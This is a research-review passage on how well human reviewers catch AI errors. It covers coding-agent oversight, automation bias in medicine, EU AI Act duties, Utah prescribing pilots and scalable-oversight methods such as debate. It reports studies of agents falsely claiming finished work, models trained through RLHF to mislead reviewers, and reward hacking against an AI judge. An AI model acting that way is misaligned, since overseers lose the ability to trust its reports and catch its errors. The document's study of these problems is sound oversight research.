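If programmers don't have time to read all of an agent's code, they need a quicker way to judge it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 mostly experienced developers about how they supervise agents. Few watched an agent while it worked. Afterwards, many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or assumed that an agent with a good plan had followed it. They also skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. Some still read every line, particularly when the code had to fit into a larger system.

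These shortcuts are reasonable when an error would do little harm, as in a prototype. The interviews took place in mid-2025, mostly at one large technology company, and the developers tended to give agents small tasks. Longer tasks would make the shortcuts more tempting and probably less reliable.

Passing tests are good evidence only if the tests cover what matters. Programmers can have an AI write the tests too, but then someone has to judge whether the tests are right. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) had 86 Python programmers judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a result breaks a stated rule, for example that a list must be in order. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both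 judgements.

Their catch rate was therefore 49% and their harmful override rate 26%, if we count each judgement as a final decision. By the formula for review, they would reduce the number of errors only if more than about 35% of the assertions were wrong. However, a programmer who wrongly rejects an assertion may lose only the time it takes to rewrite it, while one who accepts a wrong assertion can make a faulty program appear to work.

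Plain-language explanations did not help overall. With poor explanations, the programmers were less accurate than with good ones and more confident than with none. Older AI models wrote the assertions, so current models' mistakes may be rarer or harder to see.

A person can also have working code without understanding it. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examined ten experienced developers who used the agent GitHub Copilot. One developer's solution passed 112 of 136 tests, although the developer could not explain it. Another's passed only 31, but that developer explained it well. For the other eight, test performance matched understanding. A developer like the first would have trouble finding the cause of the 24 failures or noticing a defect that no test covered.

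An agent's account of its work is a weak substitute for checking that work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. One participant believed a log that listed three items added to a shopping basket, when the basket contained only two. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. With a new display, participants found errors faster, but their judgements were hardly more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

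*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents. The problems that developers noticed became less common overall, but a growing share of them were inaccurate reports by agents about their own work. Tang and colleagues identified problems from developers' objections, so their data exclude errors that nobody noticed. The decline could mean that agents now make fewer mistakes, or that developers catch fewer of them.

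## What makes human review work better, and do laws require it?

Several changes help reviewers catch more of an AI's errors, but most also lead them to reject more of its correct outputs. Outside the laboratory, changing which cases people review and when they see the AI's output has worked best. Telling people to be careful has achieved much less. From December 2027, European law will require that people be able to oversee high-risk AI and stay aware of automation bias, but it sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch.

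### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People who answer a question before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two, and may notice when the AI is wrong. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think first. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others first had to answer the question themselves, wait 30 seconds or click a button. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient.

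| | When the AI was wrong | On all questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Answer first, wait or click | 27% | 57% |

Making people think first more than tripled the share of the AI's errors they corrected, though they still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so they must also have rejected more correct suggestions. The figures in the table imply that they were right on about 67% of the questions the AI got right, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. The gain and the loss roughly cancel out when the AI is wrong a quarter of the time. If it were wrong only 5% of the time, the same changes would lower overall accuracy by almost 4 percentage points.

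The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a 30-second wait. Participants found these designs more complex, and those who liked a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also reports that, in earlier work, the designs that most reduced over-reliance were often the most frustrating. A company that chooses a design by its users' ratings may therefore end up with reviewers who catch few of the AI's errors.

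The effect looks smaller among professionals. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of animals. Those who judged first, before seeing the AI's flags, reported 65% of the findings that the AI flagged, compared with 71% for those who saw the flags from the start. On findings that experts seldom dispute, judging first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. With so few radiologists, these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, judging first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. Judging first took no extra time, since both groups spent about 190 seconds on an image.

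The veterinary radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements, and only about 5% of those where they disagreed with the AI. In the Milan mammography experiment, radiologists who had judged first still switched from a correct grade to the AI's wrong one about a third of the time. Judging first protects people from the AI's errors only if they keep their own answer, and people who always keep it don't benefit when the AI is right.

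Other tests of having people judge before they see the AI's opinion have had mixed results. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, diagnoses were 85% accurate when clinicians saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they judged first, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone scored 90%. But *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that Green and Chen found in a large 2019 study that people made better decisions with an AI if they judged first.

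A more certain benefit of judging first is that it leaves a record. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends storing the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that a hospital can count how often the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one. It describes a test in which 20 people scanned the same five patients and decided whether to do a biopsy. Having their decisions from both before and after they saw the AI's result made it possible to check whether the AI helped. The decisions were right 69.8% of the time before and 69.2% afterwards.

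### Keeping the judgements separate

Another option is never to show people the AI's answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

The researchers compared this with ordinary AI advice in ten existing datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. Separate judgement was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The difference comes from the third of cases in which the person and the AI disagreed:

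| | AI right, person wrong at first | AI wrong, person right at first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| Final answer right with AI advice | 34% | 80% |
| Final answer right with a tiebreaker | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. Tiebreakers, who never saw the AI's answer, agreed with it much more often when it was right, but they also agreed with it in about half of the cases where it was wrong. They can't have been deferring to the AI, so its errors were probably on cases that people also found hard.

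Separate judgement, the more accurate procedure, therefore caught fewer of the AI's errors. Its final answers were about 12 points less accurate than those made with advice when the AI was wrong, and about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so in every 100 cases separate judgement preserved about eight more correct answers but let through about three more errors. It is the better choice unless an uncaught error does at least about three times as much harm as wrongly overturning a correct answer. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time and the effects stayed the same, that threshold would be about 17 times.

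These results come from recombining decisions that people had made alone, so nobody actually used the tiebreaker procedure. The comparison also favours the procedure, because it needs a second person in 22 to 49% of cases, while AI advice needs only one person. The procedure did worse than AI advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons, all on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time and a tiebreaker's decision was therefore little better than a guess.

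Breast screening provides some evidence from practice. ScreenTrustCAD got good results with separate first readings, and PRAIM, which delayed the AI's alerts, is the best real-world example of letting people judge first.

### Telling reviewers how the system fails

In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) tested warnings in three experiments, each with 40 people who had no medical training. Participants learned to spot a few example cancers, then searched mammograms. A red box marked the cancer on some mammograms, marked the wrong place on others and was absent from the rest.

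In the first experiment, half the participants read that the marks greatly helped people find cancers, and the other half read that the marks could cause them to miss one. The warning made no difference. The second experiment used a much stronger warning, that the marks were often wrong and participants should ignore them. Participants who read this warning missed fewer cancers when the mark was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms. They did no worse at finding cancers that were marked correctly.

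The warning made no detectable difference on cancers without a mark, the kind of miss that is hardest for readers to notice. Skitka's training about automation bias had the same limitation. When Kunar and Watson reduced the share of mammograms with cancer from 50% to 10%, the strong warning no longer reduced misses, only false alarms. The share in screening is even lower, at less than 1%.

The comparison group in the later experiments was also told to use the marks, so some of the difference may come from encouraging that group rather than from warning the other. A hospital that has just bought an AI cannot reasonably tell its radiologists to ignore it.

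It would be more practical to tell reviewers which kinds of cases the AI gets wrong. A radiologist who knows that the software often misses lobular cancers can look for them specifically, rather than having to distrust every result equally. Someone would have to find out where the AI fails, and check again after each update.

### When do explanations help?

An explanation helps a reviewer catch errors if it makes the answer quicker to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested this with mazes. People had to work out which exit a path led to, and a simulated AI suggested one. When the maze was hard, explanations reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, because following the AI's route was much easier than solving the maze. When the maze was easy, people could check the answer themselves and explanations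 made little difference.

Unlike a route through a maze, most explanations give reasons why an answer is plausible, and a wrong answer can have plausible reasons too. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, describes a randomised study in which a systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and explanations did not fully undo the harm. In the meal experiment, people who saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation corrected only 8% of its errors. No group saw the suggestion without an explanation, so that result can't be attributed to the explanation.

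This may be why Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on average. An AI that summarises a contract could explain its summary by linking each claim to the clause it relies on, which a reviewer could check in seconds. A paragraph about why the summary is reliable would give the reviewer nothing to check.

### Planting known errors

Airports have long tested baggage screeners by adding pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags. The software records whether the screener spots the weapon, then reveals that it was fake. Because the airport knows where every fake weapon is, it can calculate the share that screeners catch, which it can't do for real weapons.

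The same method works for AI output if someone can remove the planted errors before they do harm. In its experiment with dangerous commands, Anthropic prevented harm by making sure that approved commands never ran. The main difficulty is getting enough data. If a reviewer catches 10 of 25 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 59%. If a team catches 160 of 400, the range narrows to between 35% and 45%. An organisation can therefore measure a team's catch rate fairly quickly, but needs a long time to compare individual reviewers.

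Planted errors may also raise the catch rate, because people find common targets more easily than rare ones. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback made people better at finding rare targets afterwards. The practice worked by making people more willing to report a target, so it should also increase false alarms. Showing that fake weapons help screeners find real bombs is difficult because real bombs are so rare.

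The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is a reliable measure only if those errors resemble the AI's own. If they are cruder, reviewers will seem better than they are, and if they look artificial, reviewers may learn to recognise them. The best source is probably the AI's past errors, although these exclude any kind of error that nobody has ever caught.

### Fewer decisions, and the right ones

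Asking people to decide less often should leave them more time and attention for each decision. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission requests, which fits this idea but doesn't show that they catch more errors.

Better evidence comes from hospital software that warns doctors when two drugs may interact. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same list of interactions. One sorted its alerts by severity and interrupted doctors only for the more serious ones, while the other treated all alerts alike. Doctors acted on 29% of the moderately severe alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the first hospital's software did not allow doctors to override those. The hospitals may have differed in other ways,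 and the study measured how often doctors obeyed alerts, not how often the alerts were right.

Another way to reduce the number of decisions is to send people only the cases that are most likely to contain an error. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, and 40 of the errors are in the 200 outputs that the AI is least sure about. (These numbers are illustrative.)

| | Review all 1,000 | Review the 200 least certain |
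| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors within reach | 50 | 40 |
| Catch rate on those | 40% | 60% |
| Errors caught | 20 | 24 |
| Correct outputs spoiled (2% of those reviewed) | 19 | 3 |
| Errors left | 49 | 29 |

The higher catch rate assumes that reviewers do better when they have five times as long per output and one output in five contains an error. But most of the improvement comes from fewer spoiled outputs, because reviewers can't wrongly change a correct output they never see. Even if their catch rate stayed at 40%, only 37 errors would remain.

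The disadvantage is that nobody can catch the 10 errors in the other 800 outputs, which the AI was confident about. If the AI became overconfident after an update, more errors would fall among those outputs and reviewers would see fewer. Checking a small random sample of them would eventually reveal this.

Selective review has the best evidence from practice. MASAI and the Córdoba programme both used it and found more cancers with much less reading, though neither reported a catch rate. The evidence for warnings, explanations and enforced waits still comes mostly from experiments.

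### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes some uses of AI as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants and assessing whether people can repay a loan. Article 14 requires the developers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when something is wrong, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

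It is unusual for a law to name a psychological bias, but making people aware of it is one of the weaker remedies, judging by the results of Kunar and Watson's mild warning and Skitka's training. The duty to explain a system's limits is more promising if developers say which cases the system gets wrong. The duty to let people overrule the system is necessary for review to catch any errors, but it doesn't help when the reviewer doesn't notice the error.

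Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out another problem with the Act, which places the duty concerning automation bias on developers even though the bias also depends on where and how people work. A developer can't control whether a hospital gives its staff two minutes per case or ten. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards accompanying the Act should draw on research about automation bias and hold both developers and users of AI responsible.

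Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by matching a face on camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If two reviewers each independently caught 40% of false matches, together they would catch 64%. They will probably catch fewer, because both start from the AI's match and some faces are hard for everyone to tell apart.

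None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, with an extra year for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A recent amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). That leaves time to write standards that define "effectively". A standard could require developers to plant errors and report how many of them reviewers catch.

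### Could requiring oversight do harm?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. In his view, requiring oversight anyway makes flawed algorithms seem safe enough to adopt. When one of them causes harm, the official who approved its output gets the blame instead of the agency that bought it or the company that sold it.

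The EU's data protection law restricts important decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organization might avoid the rule by adding a person who approves every output. The EU's highest court narrowed this loophole in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to show that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the form of oversight it plans. The public could then review the plan and reject it. If the evidence showed that people could not oversee the algorithm, the agency could not use human oversight to justify adopting it.

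The evidence for the first step of Green's argument is good but not uniform. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, but Yan's participants blocked most of the unwanted actions. The second step is harder to test, since nobody can observe which algorithms governments would have adopted without a promise of oversight. CAD's history partly fits the second step, since radiologists always had the final say and clinics adopted CAD before there was good evidence that it helped. But Medicare's payments probably did more to spread CAD than any reassurance about oversight.

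Some legal scholars reply that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list others, such as treating people with dignity, giving them a decision-maker who can justify the result, or slowing the process down. An official who explains a refused benefit to the applicant may be worth having even if the official rarely finds a mistake. These other reasons don't justify laws that rely on people to catch errors, and Crootof and colleagues also want lawmakers to say which role they intend the person to play.

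Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers are unreliable but proposes overseeing them too, much as democracies check their officials rather than trust them outright. This proposal is compatible with Green's, and both would require someone to check whether reviewers do their job.

A practical objection to Green is that good evidence often comes only from using a system. In Sweden, it took a trial with more than 100,000 women to show that AI-supported screening worked. If agencies had to prove that oversight works before any use, they might never get the proof, and people would meanwhile bear the errors of the old system. A limited, closely monitored trial would answer this objection if it measured the reviewers' performance as well as the AI's.

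### What can Utah learn from 500 patients?

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. Patients give their medical history and upload photos of their face, and the AI chooses a treatment to apply to the skin. Cases that need other medicines go to a clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

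*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which physician review loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, physicians check prescriptions after the AI has issued them, and from then on they check a weekly sample. Only the first stage can stop a wrong prescription from reaching the patient.

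If the physicians find no errors in n prescriptions, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, the rate at which such a clean record would occur 5% of the time. That limit is 3% for 100 prescriptions and 0.6% for 500. But this assumes that physicians catch every error. If they catch only a fraction c of errors, the limit rises to 3/(n × c). If they catch 40%, for example, the limit is 7.5% for 100 prescriptions and 1.5% for 500.

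The table shows the chance that physicians would find at least one error, assuming one prescription per patient.

| True error rate | 100 patients, all errors caught | 500 patients, all errors caught | 100 patients, 40% caught | 500 patients, 40% caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 95% | almost 100% | 70% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% | 33% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 4% | 18% |

The first two stages should therefore reveal a common error but could easily miss one that affects one patient in 1,000. This may be acceptable for mild acne, because most wrong prescriptions would do little harm and weekly check-ins could reveal a treatment that isn't working. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That testing could rule out much rarer errors, depending on who judged the cases and how closely the cases resembled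 real patients.

The weekly samples have to show whether the AI gets worse. Suppose physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and an update raises the error rate from 1% to 3%. If they caught every error, they would find about eight in three months, out of 260 prescriptions, instead of three. They would need roughly that long to be fairly confident that the AI had gotten worse. If they caught 40% of the errors, they would need more than seven months.

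Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has a similar design. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board wrote to object to the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state declined to suspend it. A physician was still reviewing every renewal at the time.

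The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the incidents in Doctronic's pilot posed at most a "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients. But the figures come from comparing the AI's decisions with those of the supervising clinicians, so a wrong renewal counts as agreement if the clinician approves it. Planting some faulty renewals would show how often clinicians miss them. If they missed half, a clean record for 250 renewals would be compatible with an error rate as high as 2.4%, instead of 1.2%.

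## What does this imply for overseeing AI whose work people struggle to judge?

Human approval is weak evidence that work is correct when people struggle to judge it. Help from another AI strengthens that evidence only if the help makes errors easier to check. In a large 2026 experiment, people who had an AI's help corrected fewer of a model's errors than people who worked alone. Developers also train AI on people's judgments, so the AI can learn to repeat errors that reviewers approve.

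Researchers in the field of scalable oversight look for better methods. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the problem as assessing AI on tasks where expertise, cost or time limits human evaluation. A long program can therefore count as hard to judge even if an expert could check it in a week, because nobody will pay for that every time.

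### How training can reward a missed error

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the language model over many rounds so that the reward model scores its answers higher. In a variant, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge gives the scores.

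This can make errors harder to catch without anyone intending it. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers. Half are obvious, and reviewers catch 90% of those. The other half are subtle, and reviewers catch 30%. The effect of training then depends on what replaces the errors that reviewers caught:

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Missed | Catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
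| Before training | 50 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Caught errors become correct answers | 5 | 35 | 15 | 25 | 38% |
| Caught obvious errors become subtle ones | 5 | 95 | 33 | 67 | 33% |

The reviewers are equally careful in all three rows. In the second row, the catch rate falls but training has still helped, because fewer errors get through. In the third row, the AI is wrong as often as before and reviewers approve many more of its errors.

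In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found a result similar to the one in the third row. They trained models on rewards that stood in for human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 points on programming problems. People might have caught more of these errors with more time, but reviewers at work are often short of time too.

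In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google's Gemini models on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Only the researchers had the answer key. The judge's approval kept rising, while the share of correct answers peaked at about 73% and then fell. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. A developer without the answer key would have seen only the rising approval. Because the judge was an AI, the experiment can't show how quickly a human judge would be misled.

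### Letting AI help the judge

The main proposal in scalable oversight is to use AI to help the judge. An AI critic can point out flaws in an answer. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the judge decides which is right. A third approach, recursive reward modelling, splits a task into smaller problems. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a more cooperative debate, in which the AI systems reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify.

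Chess illustrates why debate might work. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win from a certain position. A beginner can't examine the billions of ways the game could continue. But if two perfect players play it out, the beginner only has to recognise checkmate at the end. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites the general result that debate with perfect play lets a judge with limited computing time answer any question in a class called PSPACE. Computer scientists believe this class contains much harder questions than such a judge could answer alone.

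In practice, debaters argue imperfectly and judges make mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win.

A judge with an AI critic is also in much the same position as a radiologist with CAD. The judge can examine the critic's objections, but can catch an error the critic misses only by checking the whole answer unaided. Judges are given critics because that check is too hard or takes too long.

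Unlike CAD, debate gives each debater an incentive to expose what the other leaves out and a chance to answer false accusations. This doesn't help if neither debater finds the flaw, which is more likely when both are copies of the same model, as they were in the experiments by Carro and Kenton.

### Do critiques and debates help people?

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries of texts. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had planted. But the researchers also found evidence that a model's critique can omit relevant knowledge the model has about a flaw. A short critique could therefore mislead a judge who takes it as a sign of a good answer.

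OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024), which critiques computer code, found more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT found about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) also note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that the team did not outperform the AI. The people seem to have helped mainly by rejecting false alarms, as the NHS arbitration panels did.

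The first debate experiments, in 2022, mostly failed to make judges more accurate on questions about a text they could not read in full. Akbir Khan and colleagues got much better results in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Only the debaters could read the story being discussed, and they could support their arguments with verified quotations from it. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Judges became more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness.

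This setting favors debate because the judge lacks only access to the text, and debaters can provide that through quotations anyone can understand. But someone judging advanced mathematics may have the whole proof and still not follow it. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2024 study found that when the judge could see all the information the debaters had, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

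Carro's own experiment is closer to that harder case. The judges were people without expertise in the subjects, which included supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI instead argued for one answer, sometimes the wrong one, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

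The gain from debate is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weak. The percentages are consistent with 92 people giving 38 correct answers before the debate and 53 after. With so few people, the true accuracy after a debate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The study also arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. A group that starts below 50% can improve just by becoming unsure and guessing. The judges who heard a single AI started at 51%, so guessing would not have improved their accuracy.

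Debate has also helped people judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many have strong views. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, and AI judges that imitated people with various backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. The higher score seems to favour replacing human judges, though AI judges had mixed results in Carro's experiments. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

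Debate can also be used to train models. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics experiment, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones held roughly steady for much longer. The trained model peaked at 74.7% correct, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the answer key. But this worked only because they limited the length of the critiques. In early tests without a limit, training taught the critic to win the judge's approval almost every time by writing at length, whether or not the answer was right.

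### Which help preserves the catch rate?

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested many kinds of help on one realistic task, deciding whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. They built an AI checker that searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict with reasons. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, taking the majority verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

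The checker was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while individual people were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while majority votes of several people were right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then varied what people saw when judging the uncertain sentences. Showing the search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict worked best. This raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. So the evidence reduced harmful overrides without lowering the catch rate.

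Showing the reasoning and verdict as well raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made people less accurate than unaided judges when the AI was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments, as in a short debate, did not detectably help or harm them. Quotations may work better because a reader can compare them directly with the sentence, whereas reasoning already includes a conclusion.

With quotations and majority votes, the combined system was right on 91.3% of all sentences. By subtraction, about 125 of the AI's 236 errors were in sentences it was confident about, which people did not judge. These make up about three quarters of the combined system's errors.

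The benefit of the quotations also disappeared as people gained practice. In a later round, unaided people were right on 82.7% of all sentences. On the uncertain sentences, quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and the full output with verdict and confidence now made people less accurate. An organisation that tests its review process once, with beginners, could therefore keep using a form of help after it has started to make reviewers less accurate.

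### More help, fewer corrections

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Its 416 participants judged, for example, whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. The human answer to each question was the majority answer of three people.

One group worked alone. A second saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, in random order, each with a short justification. A third worked with Gemini, which split the task into parts, filled in its high-confidence answers and left the rest to the person. The table compares people's answers with those the two models gave on their own. The override rates are calculated from the paper's other figures.

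| Help | Model's own accuracy | Catch rate | Harmful override rate | People's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, compared with Sonnet | 65.3% | 36.7% | 24% | 62.5% |
| Three candidate answers from Sonnet | 65.3% | 20.6% | 16% | 61.7% |
| None, compared with Gemini | 63.4% | 36.2% | 22% | 62.5% |
| Task split by Gemini | 63.4% | 21.8% | 11% | 64.5% |

Both kinds of help lowered the catch rate by around 15 percentage points. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would have concluded that Gemini's help worked, since accuracy rose by 2 points. But in oversight, missing an error and raising a false alarm are seldom equally bad. On detailed plans that were unsafe, people working alone gave the right answer 89.7% of the time. This fell to 81.2% with one kind of help and 84.9% with the other, while accuracy on safe plans improved.

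Shi and colleagues did not assign the conditions in a way that proves the help caused these differences. The assistants also could not search the web, while the models they were compared with could on two of the datasets. That may explain part of the drop, because people sometimes got worse advice than the model's answer in the table. It can't explain the results on unsafe plans, which came from a different dataset.

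The details suggest why the two methods failed. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but a correct one was also on the list, people who picked from the list chose the correct one only 11% and 16% of the time on two of the datasets. They could not see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. More likely, they found the same wrong answer convincing. Splitting the task mostly turned people into reviewers again. On questions about different cultures, for example, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts.

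People can still contribute, because their errors overlapped less with a model's errors than the two models' errors did with each other (a correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.60). If someone could always tell whether to believe the person or Sonnet, the pair would be right 78.0% of the time. But none of the methods tested for choosing between them worked reliably. Even with the best method picked for each of 260 set-ups, the combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that combining people and AI gained only 0.4 points over AI alone.

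### When experts disagree about the right answer

All of these experiments had an answer key, but some of the most important work has none, so researchers have to use expert opinion instead. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. This matters because AI companies may come to rely on AI for such research, and a poor choice of direction can waste months.

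Experienced safety researchers scored the AI-written proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four researchers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, one pair's scores predicted which of two proposals the other pair preferred only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only preferences that researchers felt strongly about.

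Baig and colleagues then kept only comparisons where the scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice in 77% of the remaining 92 pairs of proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, with a margin of about 10 points either way, so it could be little better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the best models on general tests of AI agents, performed near chance.

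Even the 77% measures agreement, and nobody knows how often the experts were right. The pairs are also the easy cases, because Baig and colleagues removed those on which researchers were unsure or saw little difference. Experts might all miss a subtle flaw in an AI-written proposal and still agree with one another.

AI does much better at safety research when its results can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, each measured by public benchmarks. The best methods reduced the misbehaviour significantly. AI could therefore speed up the measurable parts of safety research long before anyone can tell whether it is choosing good directions.

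### What carries over from mammography?

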